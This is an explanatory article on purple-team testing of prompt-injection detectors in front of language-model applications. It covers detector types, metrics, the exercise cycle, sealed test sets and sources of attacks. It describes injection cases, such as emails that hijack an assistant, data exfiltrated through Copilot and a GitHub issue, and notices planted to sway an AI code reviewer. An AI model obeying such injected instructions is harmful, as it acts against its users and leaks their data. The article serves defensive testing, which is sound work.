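# Purple-team testing of prompt-injection detectors

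## Prompt injection, detectors, and red, blue and purple teams

Purple-team testing of a prompt-injection detector is a joint exercise between attackers and defenders, a practice that comes from computer security. The detector is a filter in front of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, and is meant to spot text that carries hidden instructions. The attackers send the detector realistic attacks mixed with ordinary emails, documents and records. The defenders count the attacks it catches and the ordinary texts it wrongly stops, then adjust it, and both sides try again.

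### Instructions hidden in data

An application built on a language model usually combines two pieces of text into one request. One is the developer's instruction, such as to summarise whatever follows, and the other is data, which can come from anyone. If the data contains commands, the model may carry those out too. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) traces this weakness to the model receiving both pieces as a single string. *Prompt injection* is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions in this way.

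Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise a supplier's message about a late delivery. The sender has added a sentence telling the assistant to leave out the delivery and write a short poem about tea. If the assistant writes the poem, the injection worked. This is an *indirect* injection, because the instruction came from data the model read rather than from the user. In a *direct* injection, the user types the instruction, for example by telling a shop's customer-service bot to forget about orders and write a poem.

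A poem does no harm, but harmful instructions can reach the model the same way. The risk grows when the application is an *agent*, in which the model can call tools, such as a mail search or a payment function, and choose its next step from the text they return (*tool output*). Kale and Vishwanath (2026) recount several demonstrations on real products in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. In one, an attacker could get internal data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot just by sending the user an email, and the user didn't have to click on anything. In another, a message in a public GitHub issue led an agent to publish data from its user's private repositories.

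Jacob and colleagues focus on indirect injection and treat plain chatbot conversation as free of injections, since people are unlikely to attack themselves and there is no application prompt to subvert. That assumption is reasonable for a general chatbot but would be a poor one for the shop's bot, whose developer wrote instructions that a customer might want to override.

Jailbreaking is a different attack, though people often confuse the two. A jailbreak is meant to get a model to produce harmful content despite its safety training, while an injection is meant to replace the application's task, and the new task can be harmless, like the poem. The documentation for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a widely available detector, covers both attacks, but the detector labels each input only "benign" or "malicious". To measure how well such a tool detects injections, a team therefore has to keep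 jailbreaks out of the test set or count them separately.

Kale and Vishwanath count text in a tool output as an injection if it directs the agent towards anything its user did not request. An email that asks colleagues to bring a laptop to Thursday's workshop doesn't count, because its instruction is addressed to human readers. Real mailboxes and calendars contain many such instructions, which are a common source of false alarms.

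### Detectors and the alternatives to them

A detector scores text for prompt injection before the application acts on it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) sorts defenses into three families. Developers can train the model to ignore instructions that appear in data, design the system so that untrusted data never reaches the component that plans actions, or run a separate detector over untrusted text and drop what it flags. Detectors are the easiest to adopt because they require no change to the model or the agent, but this also means the model remains just as vulnerable to any injection the detector misses.

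The simplest detector is a set of rules that flags any text matching a list of suspicious phrases or patterns. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) assesses keyword matching as a way to decide from a model's response whether an attack succeeded. It finds that the method is easy to control, because anyone can lengthen or shorten the list, but that it ignores meaning and misses anything not on the list. The same is true when keyword matching screens inputs. An attacker can reword a sentence to avoid a match, and a security newsletter that quotes a known attack will also be flagged.

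Small fine-tuned classifiers are the most common type of released detector. A developer takes a compact language model and trains it further on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text so that it can score new text. Fourteen of the fifteen detectors that Liu compared have fewer than 600 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards. Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions that Meta labels 86M and 22M, for millions of parameters. It takes at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so Meta advises developers to split longer texts into segments and scan them in parallel. Meta also recommends training the model further on data from the application where it will be used.

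A *judge* is a general-purpose language model that receives a question about the text. Liu gave two such models, with seven and eight billion parameters, the user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output contained an attempt to get the assistant to act beyond that request. The score was the probability of the answer "Yes" relative to "No". Most small classifiers never receive the user's request, so they cannot identify a poem about tea as out of place. However, a judge's verdict depends on how the question is worded, and Kale and Vishwanath put the delay at around a second per item, which adds up for an agent that reads dozens of tool outputs in one task.

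*Probes* work from the inside of the model that they protect. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers at each of its layers, its *activations* or hidden states. A linear probe takes one such list, *h*, and computes

score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *w* is a list of learned weights, *b* a learned constant, and σ a function that squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Kale and Vishwanath read *h* at the last token before the agent begins its reply, when the model has already processed the newest tool output. A probe costs very little because the model has done nearly all the computation anyway. The catch is access: only someone who can read the hidden states can use one. In practice that means the company that runs the model, or a team that hosts an open model on its own machines.

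### Where a detector sits and what a flag does

A developer can place a detector on the user's input, documents the application retrieves, tool outputs, or the actions an agent proposes. Jacob and colleagues distinguish a detector that an application's developer runs on outgoing requests from one that a model provider runs on everything its customers send. The provider's job is harder because its traffic includes a huge volume of ordinary chat, almost none of which contains an injection, and every false alarm there causes a needless refusal.

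Some products place checks at more than one point. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent with two checks. A probe scans tool outputs, such as files and web pages, before they reach the agent, and a judge examines riskier actions, such as shell commands, before they run. The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic strips out the tool outputs so that injected text in them cannot influence it. The judge is not strictly an injection detector, because it blocks dangerous actions whatever prompted them. According to The Hacker News (2025), Meta's LlamaFirewall toolkit similarly combines Prompt Guard 2 with a check that inspects the agent's reasoning for signs that someone has hijacked its goal.

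Deployments respond to a flag in different ways. In the setting that Jacob and colleagues describe, the detector blocks the request and the user gets a refusal. Liu assumes that the deployment either drops the flagged tool output or stops the task and asks a human, and counts the task as lost in both cases. Anthropic's probe lets the text through with a warning to treat the content as suspect and keep to what the user asked for. When the action judge blocks something, the agent is given the reason and may try another way. After three denials in a row, or twenty in total, the system hands over to a person.

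A flag can also trigger aližcloser check. Kale and Vishwanath study probes as a fast first filter that sends suspicious items to a slower second stage. Anthropic's action judge follows the same pattern, though its published figures concern risky actions and not injections. In a sample of 10,000 real tool calls, the first stage alone flagged 8.5 per cent of benign actions, and adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4 per cent. The share of dangerous actions missed, measured on only 52 real cases, rose from 6.6 to 17 per cent. The second stage can only clear actions that the first stage flagged, so it removes false alarms but also lets some dangerous actions through.

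The seriousness of a detector's error depends on what the product does after a flag. The same false alarm may make a user lose the whole task in one product and only use a second of computing time in another.

### Red, blue and purple

The colours go back to American military simulations of the early 1960s, in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. In computer security, a *red team* attacks an organisation's systems with its permission, as a real adversary would, and a *blue team* defends them. In the classic exercise, the defenders get no warning, since part of the purpose is to see whether they notice the attack. Purpura and colleagues use "red teaming" more loosely for language models, to mean proactively attacking or testing a model to find its vulnerabilities.

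In a *purple team*, the red and blue teams work together, sharing results as they go to improve a defence. This removes the element of surprise, but it lets the red team repeat the same attack while the blue team adjusts its alarms and watches the effect. The approach suits a prompt-injection detector well, because the team can change a threshold in moments and immediately rerun a thousand stored samples. A full exercise has more steps, from agreeing the scope to retesting after each change.

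Meta also uses the word "purple" in a project name, which can mislead. *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) introduced a collection of open safety tools. Meta took the name from the security practice, reasoning that generative AI needs both attack and defense. The first release contained CyberSec Eval, a set of security benchmarks for language models, and Llama Guard, a classifier that filters a model's inputs and outputs. The release barely covered prompt injection. Willison (2023), a software developer who follows the subject closely, found a single mention in the accompanying guide, which wrongly described injection as an attempt to get around content restrictions.

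In April 2025, Meta's *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025) announced two additions to the project that deal with prompt injection, LlamaFirewall and Prompt Guard 2. The project is now called Llama Protections, and Meta's *Llama Protections* page also lists tests of how susceptible a model is to injection. The old name survives in places such as the PurpleLlama code repository, which NVIDIA (2025) links to for Prompt Guard 2. A purple team may well use these tools, but a purple-team test also requires attackers and defenders who respond to each other's results.

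### Detection rate, false-positive rate and threshold

A detector is tested on *samples*, which are either injected (containing a prompt injection) or benign. The detector either flags a sample or lets it pass, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected samples | 160 (caught) | 40 (missed) | 200 |
| Benign samples | 20 (false alarms) | 980 (rightly passed) | 1,000 |

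The *detection rate*, also called the true-positive rate or recall, is the share of injected samples that the detector flags, here 160 out of 200, or 80 per cent. Some authors, including Anthropic, report its complement, the false-negative rate, which would be 20 per cent. The *false-positive rate*, or FPR, is the share of benign samples that the detector flags, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2 per cent. Overall accuracy is a bad substitute for these two rates. It is 95 per cent in this table, but a detector that never flagged anything would still reach 83 per cent, because most of the samples are benign. The share of alarms that are genuine in live use depends on both rates and on how rare attacks are.

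Most detectors produce a score, and a person has to choose the *threshold*, the score at or above which the detector flags an input. Suppose the table came from a threshold of 0.5. Raising it to 0.9 might leave 120 injected samples and 3 benign ones flagged, for a detection rate of 60 per cent and an FPR of 0.3 per cent. Each pair of detection rate and FPR is an *operating point*. A detection rate means very little without the FPR, since a detector can reach 100 per cent by flagging everything.

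Moving the threshold cannot fix every mistake. In one test, Liu ran a detector called PIGuard on a message from a simulated bank's password tool confirming that the password had been updated. PIGuard scored it 1.00, the top of the scale. Any threshold high enough to let that message pass would also let nearly every attack pass.

People who work on detectors use "calibrate" for two separate jobs. One is choosing the threshold, which is what a purple team does when it calibrates an alarm. This can be done without any attacks. For example, one of the settings in Kale and Vishwanath's experiments is the threshold that flags 1 per cent of an application's own normal tool outputs.

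The other job is making the scores match real probabilities, so that about 80 per cent of all inputs scored 0.8 contain an injection. A detector can be well calibrated in the first sense but badly calibrated in the second. If an engineer squared every score and the threshold, so that a threshold of 0.5 became 0.25, the detector would flag the same inputs as before, but scores that had matched the probabilities would no longer do so. Probabilities also depend on the mix of samples. One sample in six in the table is an injection, and scores that match that mix would be far too high for a mailbox where one message in ten thousand is an attack. A team that only blocks or passes text can tolerate this mismatch, but a team that shows the score to a human reviewer as "80 per cent likely to be an attack" needs the second kind of calibration too.

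## How a joint test runs, from scope to retest

A purple-team test of a detector runs as a cycle. The red and blue teams agree on what to test, measure the detector's current performance, run attacks while both watch the logs, find the cause of each error, fix it and run the same samples again. SCYTHE's *Purple Team Exercise Framework v2* (2021), a free guide from a company that sells attack-simulation software, describes the core of this cycle for attacks on computer networks. A coordinator presents an attack technique, and the participants state which defence they expect to respond. The red team carries out the attack on a shared screen and gives the exact time and target, while the blue team uses its normal procedures to look for evidence of it. If a quick adjustment could help, the blue team makes it and the red team repeats the attack before moving to the next technique.

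### Agreeing the scope

When the teams test a company's email assistant that can read a user's mail and calendar and send replies, they first list the text an outsider could put in front of the model. Anyone can send an email or a calendar invitation, so the list includes subject lines, message bodies, attachments and invitation descriptions. It doesn't include the staff directory, unless outsiders can edit it. Purpura and colleagues point out that the ways into a system also depend on its conversation history and access rights. If the assistant remembers earlier messages, an attacker could spread an instruction over several emails, which a test made up of single emails would miss.

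The teams then list the harms a prompt injection could cause, from serious ones such as sending a customer list to a stranger to nuisances such as writing an unwanted poem. They use this list to choose attacks and decide what counts as a successful one.

Teams can easily skip this step by downloading a public attack collection. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate red-team datasets. They concluded that the practitioners' idea of risk led them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular users. The study concerns red teaming in general, but the same problem could arise here, since a public collection may contain no calendar invitations.

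The scope must also state where the samples enter. A team needs to send them both straight to the detector, which tests the classifier alone, and to a test mailbox, which also checks whether the application passes every field to the detector. In January 2025, the software-security foundation OWASP (2025) announced a guide to red teaming generative AI that covers both the model and the system around it. The newsletter Resilient Cyber summarises the guide's four phases as model, implementation, system and runtime, with tests of guardrails (protective filters such as detectors) in the implementation phase.

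Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* dates version 1.0 of OWASP's guide to November 2025. The guide has separate tests for direct and indirect injection, and most of the work for the email assistant falls under indirect injection. According to *Purple Team Exercise Framework V4*, the current version of SCYTHE's guide also covers OWASP's list of ten leading risks for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

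### Who does what, and what they write down

In SCYTHE's guide, managers approve the goals and budget, and a coordinator runs the exercise and keeps the notes. For the email assistant, the red team writes and sends the attacks. The blue team, made up of the engineers who run the detector and the application, searches the logs and makes the repairs. The product's owner decides which harms matter most and how many false alarms users will put up with.

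Promptfoo's *OWASP Red Teaming* quotes guidance from NIST, the American standards institute, that links the quality of AI red teaming to the team's background and knowledge. For this test, that is a reason to include someone who handles supplier mail every day and knows what a normal request looks like. A company that hires outside testers can consult OWASP's published criteria for judging red-teaming vendors.

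Before the first run, the coordinator records the detector's version, its threshold, how it divides long texts and any cleaning the application does first, such as removing web formatting. For a judge, the coordinator also records the exact wording of the question. If an outside company hosts the detector, the record should include the date, because the company may update the model without notice.

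Each sample then gets its own record. An invented one might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sample | Invitation 31, second version |
| Entry point | Description field of a calendar invitation |
| Label | Injected; two readers agreed |
| Attacker's goal | Send the user's calendar to an outside address |
| Detector | Version 1.4, threshold 0.5, segments of 512 tokens |
| Text received | Complete, 140 tokens, copy stored |
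| Expected result | Flag |
| Score and verdict | 0.31, passed |
| What the application did | The assistant sent the calendar |
| Cause | Score below the threshold |
| Repair and owner | Add similar invitations to the training data; detector engineer |
| Retest | Version 1.5 scored it 0.77 and flagged it |

The detector would still have missed the attack even if the assistant had ignored the instruction and the attack had failed. Recording detection and attack success separately lets the team calculate a rate for each.

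The "expected result" field comes from SCYTHE's practice of writing down in advance what each technique should trigger and who should be able to observe it. Comparing these expectations with the results exposes mistaken beliefs. For example, if the engineers expect a flag but find no log entry, they learn that the application never sends the tested input field to the detector.

### The baseline and the attack rounds

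The team first runs its stored injected and benign samples through the detector, before anyone changes a setting. Without this baseline, nobody can tell whether a later repair helped. Suppose the detector catches 160 of 200 injected samples and wrongly flags 20 of 1,000 benign ones, the same invented counts as before.

SCYTHE advises red teams to test their attacks beforehand on separate machines with the same configuration. The red team can send each sample to a copy of the assistant with its detector switched off. This shows which injections change what the assistant does, and so which ones could cause harm if the detector missed them. Meanwhile, the blue team confirms that the logs work and that the test mailbox isn't on a list of trusted senders whose messages skip the detector.

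During the attack rounds, the red team sends a sample and announces its number, and the blue team finds the matching log entry. If the detector misses the sample, both teams review the entry immediately, while the red team can still explain what it was trying to do. If the detector catches it, the red team can vary the wording and send it again. The coordinator gives every changed setting a new version number so that results from different thresholds aren't added together.

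If the detector blocks an attack, the attack never reaches the safeguards behind it, so those safeguards go untested. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) describes a method that bank testers use to help with this, called "catch-and-release". The defenders report what they have spotted, the testers confirm that it belongs to the test, and the defenders release the blocked machine or account so that the exercise can continue. A detector team can do the same on a test system by recording the flag and then letting the text through to see whether anything else stops it.

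### Finding the cause of an error

A detector's score is only one possible reason for a missed attack. The ECB's guidance suggests that the two teams step through past attacks together, and it separates attacks that left no trace in the defenders' logs, those that were logged but not detected, those that raised an alert nobody handled properly, and those that met an ineffective response. The same categories work for a detector, but a miss can also come from text that arrives incomplete or in pieces, or from a sample with the wrong label.

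| Cause | What the record shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The text never reached the detector | No log entry for the sample | Send that field or file type through the detector |
| The text arrived incomplete or in pieces | The stored copy is too short, or the instruction straddles two segments | Scan the whole text in overlapping segments |
| The score fell below the threshold | The complete text, with a low score | Adjust the threshold if the score was close; otherwise retrain or add another safeguard |
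| The label was wrong | A second reader finds no instruction aimed at the assistant | Correct the label and recalculate the rates |
| The detector raised a flag and nobody acted | A flag, after which the assistant used the text anyway | Repair the blocking step or the handling of alerts |

Suppose the team sorts its 40 misses by cause. Twelve were in invitation descriptions that the application never sent to the detector, and seven were split across two segments. Four were mislabeled as injections, because they only asked human readers to do something. The detector received the other 17 in full but scored them too low.

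Removing the four mislabelled samples leaves 196 real injections, of which the detector caught 160, or about 82 per cent. If it also flags the 19 incomplete injections once it receives their full text, the rate rises to 179 out of 196, or about 91 per cent, without any retraining. If the team had instead trained the detector on all 40 misses, it would have worked on the wrong problem and taught the detector that four harmless messages were attacks.

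Unhandled alerts are easy to overlook because the detection rate counts them as successes. For example, the detector might flag 160 attacks, but the assistant waits only a second for each answer before carrying on. If 10 flags arrive too late, the application stops only 150 of the attacks. When a person reviews the flags, attacks can also get through because the reviewer has too many flags to handle.

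Some repairs have a price. Scanning a long document in overlapping segments gives the detector more pieces to score, and each one is another chance for a false alarm. If the detector wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless segments, and errors on different segments are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a document of ten segments is

1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9 per cent.

In practice the errors are rarely independent, because segments of the same document resemble each other. The team should still retest long benign documents after such a change.

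Correcting labels can also distort the result. If the team rechecks only the missed samples, every sample it removes raises the detection rate. A second reader should also check some of the caught samples, ideally without knowing whether the detector flagged them.

False alarms need the same sorting. An email labeled benign may contain a real injection. Segmenting may have separated a quoted attack in a security newsletter from the sentence that introduced it. Or one automatic footer may account for 12 of the 20 false alarms, and a few benign training examples with that footer could remove those 12. Exempting the sender would be quicker but riskier, since an attacker may be able to get text into that sender's messages, for instance through a web form that sends a confirmation.

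### Repair, retest and regression tests

Every cause of a failure needs an owner, because the person who can retrain a classifier often can't change how the calendar passes on its data. The current version of SCYTHE's *Purple Team Exercise Framework* sorts failures into five types of gap, partly to show who is responsible for each repair.

The European Union's financial regulation, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (European Commission, 2025), goes further. It requires a plan that lists, for each finding, the shortcoming, its root cause, the proposed fix with its priority and expected completion, the staff responsible, and the risk of not fixing it. Recording that risk is useful for a detector because some misses will remain. A team may decide to accept an injection that can only produce a bad summary, and the plan then records the decision.

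The team first retests the failed sample, then variations of it, because a repair that catches only the red team's exact wording achieves very little. It then reruns the whole collection, including the benign samples, since a lower threshold or a retrained model can change the verdict on any of them. SCYTHE expects engineers to repeat an attack many times as they tune a defence, and recommends automating the repetition.

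Confirmed errors then become *regression tests*, stored cases that the team reruns after every change to check that old faults haven't returned. *Automating Generative AI Guidelines* (Wilson, 2025) applies this kind of automation to prompt injection, with tests that run while developers are building an application. A new detector threshold or document format should trigger the tests, just as a new model does. The team should keep unsolved misses in the collection and mark them as known, because a later version may catch them. Since everyone has access to these cases, a perfect result shows that old faults have stayed fixed but is weak evidence of how the detector will handle new attacks.

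### How banks organise purple teaming

The most formal version of the practice comes from European banking. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), large banks must undergo a simulated attack at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The Commission's regulation sets the detailed rules, which follow the ECB's TIBER-EU framework.

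These tests begin without the blue team's knowledge, and a small *control team* inside the bank manages them. An outside company studies who might attack the bank and how, and the control team's leader picks at least three scenarios. The red team then attacks live systems for at least 12 weeks. The Commission wants secrecy because staff who know about a test would probably be more alert than usual, which would change the result.

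The two teams collaborate after the attack. The red team has four weeks to deliver its report, and the blue team must deliver its own within ten weeks of the end of the attack. Within the same ten weeks, they replay the attack and hold a purple-team exercise on topics they choose together, including some the covert test couldn't cover. The ECB stresses that this exercise doesn't replace the covert test. It allows purple teaming during the attack phase only as a last resort, for example when the defenders have discovered the test and it can't continue in secret, or when their response could disrupt a critical service. It also warns that a blue team that has just spent weeks defending may find it hard to start cooperating.

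Others prefer the reverse order. In an article from the training organisation SANS, the writers say that if they were building an internal red team today, they would most likely start with a purple-team exercise to measure basic detection and get the teams working together, and only then run a stealth attack.

The SANS order makes more sense for a new detector. Early tests are likely to reveal simple wiring faults, such as the missing invitation descriptions, which the team can find without a secret attack. Once those are fixed, a test that the blue team can't prepare for is far more informative. An established detector in a high-risk product could reasonably start with the secret test.

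### What changes when the defence is a score

Much of this carries over directly to detectors, including the written scope, the coordinator, the joint reading of logs and the named owner for each repair. SCYTHE's point about network attacks also fits detectors well, because an attack technique, unlike a software vulnerability, is never simply open or closed, and no patch removes it.

In a network exercise, one attack can reveal that a server keeps no logs, and turning on logging fixes that. One missed email reveals much less about a classifier, because the same request in slightly different words might have scored above the threshold. The team therefore needs to test enough variations to estimate how often the classifier misses an attack. It should also repeat complete attacks on the assistant several times, because a language model may follow an injection on one run and not on the next.

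Adding an alarm for one suspicious command usually doesn't affect the other alarms, but retraining a classifier changes its scores on all inputs. Retraining it to catch injections in calendar invitations may therefore make it worse at detecting them in attachments.

SCYTHE's 2021 list of suggested measurements covers logging, types of detection, and the time needed to detect, investigate and repair. The biggest gap is the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, which a detector test needs to measure.

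SCYTHE's newer guide replaces pass or fail with grades from 0 (no visibility) to 5 (an automated and well-tuned response). These grades suit the process around the detector, such as how staff handle a flag, but grading the detector itself this way would hide its two most important numbers, the detection rate and the false-positive rate.

### The sealed test set

The main objection to purple teaming is that a blue team that studies every attack will tune its defence to those attacks. The Commission's worry about alert staff is a mild form of this. The effect can be much stronger with a detector, because the engineers may put the red team's samples straight into the training data. A high score on those samples afterwards shows only that the training worked on them.

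The usual reply is a *sealed test set*, a collection of samples that nobody who trains or tunes the detector may read. The red team shares most of its work but keeps some techniques back. This fits existing practice, since SCYTHE lets the coordinators decide whether participants learn the techniques in advance. The coordinator holds the sealed samples, runs them and reports only the totals. The people who write the samples should have no part in training the detector. The Commission similarly bars analysts who plan attack scenarios for a bank from working for that bank's blue team at the same time.

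It's better for the coordinator to seal every sample from a few techniques, plus some from the rest, than to seal samples at random. Suppose the red team has written 300 samples using ten techniques. If the coordinator seals 60 at random, most will closely resemble samples among the 240 that the blue team trains on, and the test will be too easy. Sealing every sample from two techniques and some from the other eight gives one result for unfamiliar techniques and another for fresh examples of familiar ones.

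The coordinator should also run the original detector on the sealed set, because the withheld techniques may be harder to detect. Suppose the original detector caught 60 per cent of attacks using the techniques covered in the exercise and 44 per cent of those using the withheld techniques, and the retrained version catches 90 and 45 per cent. The exercise has then improved the detector against the techniques it covered, but barely against the withheld ones.

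A sealed test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Each time the blue team uses sealed results to choose between versions of the detector, it fits the detector a little more closely to that set, even if nobody has read the samples. The teams should therefore agree at the start how often they will use the set. When the blue team needs the details of a failure to fix it, the sample moves to the regression tests and the red team writes a replacement.

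The reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because the same red team usually writes both the open and the sealed samples, so both reflect its habits. A real attacker may try something no one on the team thought of, and may keep changing the attack in response to the detector, which requires a different kind of test.

### A gate for retrained models

Some teams repeat the whole cycle continuously. *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, a talk on the website of CanSecWest's organiser, SecWest, describes a classifier that predicts whether a prompt is harmful, what its goal is and how it disguises that goal. The classifier covers more than prompt injection, but its retraining method would work for an injection detector too.

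The developers had almost no real attacks to learn from, so they generated artificial ones across a planned range of goals and disguises, and an automated judge checked the labels. Once the classifier was running, they tested it with automated attackers. They used the verified attacks it missed and the legitimate prompts it wrongly blocked to build the next version. A new version goes into use only if its recall (detection rate) doesn't drop and its false positives stay within a fixed limit.

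Suppose the current version detects 82 per cent of attacks and the false-positive budget is 2 per cent. A new version that detects 90 per cent of attacks but flags 3 per cent of benign text fails, while one that detects 84 per cent and flags 1.8 per cent passes. The gate makes it harder for a team to treat a higher detection rate as an improvement when it comes with too many false alarms.

The gate should use recall on the sealed set, because nearly every new version will pass if the team tests it on attacks it has just used for training. Overall recall can also hide a loss at one entry point. It could rise from 82 to 84 per cent while detection in calendar invitations fell from 80 to 50, if invitations made up a small part of the test. A separate minimum for each entry point would catch this, but each one needs enough samples to give a stable rate.

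The talk's abstract gives no figures, so it can't show how well the loop works. It reports that the automated attacks exposed confident misses and needless refusals that the developers' stored tests had not revealed. It also says that automated attackers produce a great many findings, and the developers have to weed out the false ones. Otherwise, an attack that the automated judge mislabelled would go into the next round of training as if it were a real miss.

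## Building a realistic set of attacks

An attack belongs in the test set if it could really happen to the application. For the company's email assistant, this means that the attacker controls only text an outsider could write, has a goal worth pursuing, can get that text to the model, and succeeds when no detector is running. An attack that fails one of these conditions may still reveal a fault in how the detector is connected, but it shouldn't count towards the detection rate.

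### What the attacker can write, and why

The attacker can write only the text listed in the scope, such as emails and invitations, and can't change the developer's instructions or the user's request. The attacker's knowledge is also limited. A supplier may know the user's name, but probably not which model runs the assistant or what the user will ask it today. Public attacks often assume the attacker knows more. For example, *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reproduces a template in which the attacker poses as the user and addresses the model by its product name. The template comes from AgentDojo, a widely used test environment for agents.

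Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, give their automated attack tool the user's current task and hundreds of attempts. They acknowledge that a real attacker rarely knows so much and risks discovery with every failed attempt. These attacks test how an application copes with an unusually well-informed attacker, so the team should note that assumption in its records.

Each attack's goal should come from the list of harms the teams drew up when they agreed the scope. Many public attacks have goals that would be of little use to a criminal. HiddenLayer, a security company that develops its own detector, found that a large share of the prompts in a contest dataset of 602,000 were meant only to make the model print a boast that someone had beaten it. The company expects effective attacks on a particular system to be much more specific to its field, and harder to tell from normal traffic,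 than anything in a public dataset. For the email assistant, such an attack might be a request to change a supplier's bank details, which looks much like suppliers' genuine requests.

The red team also has to drop samples whose delivery route doesn't exist in the system being tested. An instruction hidden in a code comment can't reach an assistant that never reads code. The team can often move an attack to a route that does exist, such as from a web page to a calendar invitation. The move may break the attack, for example if the calendar cuts the text short or removes its formatting, so the team has to test it again.

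### Checking that an attack works

The red team tests each attack on the copy of the assistant that has no detector. It delivers the text by the route a real attack would take and checks what the assistant does. Where possible, a small program should determine whether the attack worked, for instance by checking whether a message went to the attacker's address. The team repeats each run because an attack that works only once in five tries is still dangerous, since an attacker can send several emails.

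Two control runs catch misleading results. In one, the assistant does the same task without the injection, to check that the attacker's goal doesn't happen anyway. In the other, the user directly asks the assistant to do what the attacker wants. If it can't, perhaps because it has no permission to send attachments, no injection could make it do so either. Damianakis and Psounis used direct requests to estimate a ceiling on the attack success rate. They gave the model each attacker's goal as an ordinary user task, up to 50 times, and counted the goals it completed at least once. They note that most evaluations report no ceiling, so readers assume it is 100 per cent.

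A quicker check is to send the attacks to a few models and count refusals. When HiddenLayer did this with four datasets, the models refused the contest prompts much less often than the better attack data, which fits its view that the contest prompts are weak. However, models also don't refuse attacks that succeed, so a low refusal rate can mean that the attacks are very weak or very strong. Testers can only find out which by running the attacks in the application.

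Ineffective attacks can hide a poor detection rate on the attacks that work. Suppose the detector catches 160 of 200 injected samples, as in the earlier baseline, but a check shows that only 50 of the 200 work. The detector might have caught 135 of the 150 ineffective attacks and 25 of the 50 working ones. Its detection rate would then be 80 per cent on the whole set but 50 per cent on the working attacks. This pattern is likely with old attacks, because developers of both models and detectors have had time to train on them. Ineffective attacks can also make a detector look worse than it is. If the set contains garbled text that no model would obey, a detector that lets it pass gets a lower detection rate even though the miss is harmless.

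Most raw attack data consists of failed attempts. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people in a public competition made 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3 per cent) succeeded. In two other contests, Damianakis and Psounis found that about 2 per cent of distinct submissions succeeded.

The team should keep attacks that fail, because whether an attack works depends on the model. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, a family of open models, and none of them worked on any closed model in the competition. An attack that fails today may work after the company changes its model, so the team should record which model each attack worked on and test the attacks again after each change.

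A very resistant model creates the opposite problem, which is too few successful attacks. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the most successful attack tool that Damianakis and Psounis ran broke 6 of 97 tasks, with up to 529 attempts at each. Six attacks are too few for a good estimate of the detection rate. A team can instead verify attacks on a weaker model, as long as it reports them separately, because they show what the detector would catch if the application's model were easier to fool.

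### Where the attacks come from

Teams can take attacks from public benchmarks, competition archives, and incident or threat reports, or generate new ones. Damianakis and Psounis's PICorpus merges 20 public datasets, including benchmarks and competition data, released between January 2022 and May 2026. It holds 444,498 distinct attacks, and its licence lets anyone redistribute them. Larger collections, such as the security company Lakera's logs of over 40 million submissions, remain private. Cloudflare's threat report *Adversarial deception* (2026) covers attacks on the AI systems that check customers' code for abuse.

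| Source | Example and size | Age | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | AgentDojo: 949 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal | 2024 | A few fixed templates, familiar to developers |
| Competition archive | 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios; 95 attacks released | 2026 | Goals set by the organisers; the released attacks worked only on open models |
| Threat report | 100 malicious scripts, with injections that researchers added | March and April 2026 | One platform, one goal and one route |
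| Generated attacks | Thousands from a single tool | As new as the team likes | Repeats of whatever worked before |

Benchmarks are convenient because they come with tasks and often with programs that check success. Their main problem is age, since a detector may have trained on the test samples and a high score could reflect memorization. Size is a poor guide to quality, and merging datasets doesn't remove their biases. PICorpus over-represents English, and its indirect attacks skew towards email assistants, which suits this example but would make it less useful for testing a coding agent. HiddenLayer also found datasets that mix injections with jailbreaks or with requests for politically biased text.

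Competition attacks come from people who were trying hard to succeed, often against a live defence. But the organisers choose the goals and setting. Contestants can also fail thousands of times without consequences, whereas a criminal who sends a thousand failed emails to one company is likely to attract attention.

Threat reports are the best evidence of what attackers want, though they contain few examples. In March 2026, Cloudflare found scripts on its platform containing notices meant to persuade an AI reviewer that the code was safe. One script had thousands of lines of these notices in several languages. Cloudflare then added similar notices to 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive and tested seven models in 18,400 calls. An earlier phase with short excerpts had suggested that the notices mostly backfired. With whole scripts, they sometimes helped the attacker, depending on the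 model and the amount of text. A team that shortens its samples could therefore misjudge the same attack.

Most of the data comes from Cloudflare's experiment rather than from real attackers, and Cloudflare warns that its scripted insertions may be less subtle than real ones. The inserted text also has an unusual goal, which is to target the reviewing model itself. A team that uses a judge as its detector should add this goal to its list.

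Real attacks also turn up on the open web. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found injections at more than 12,000 of them, or about one in 100,000. Every collection of real attacks leaves out the ones nobody noticed, which are the ones a detector most needs to catch.

Generated attacks can fit the application exactly, with the right goal and route, and they are new to every detector. However, the model that writes them can refuse some goals, which leaves gaps in the set. In one of Damianakis and Psounis's AutoPI experiments, the model produced nothing usable for 24 per cent of the planned first drafts for this reason. A team should check which goals are missing, because its model may have refused the most harmful ones.

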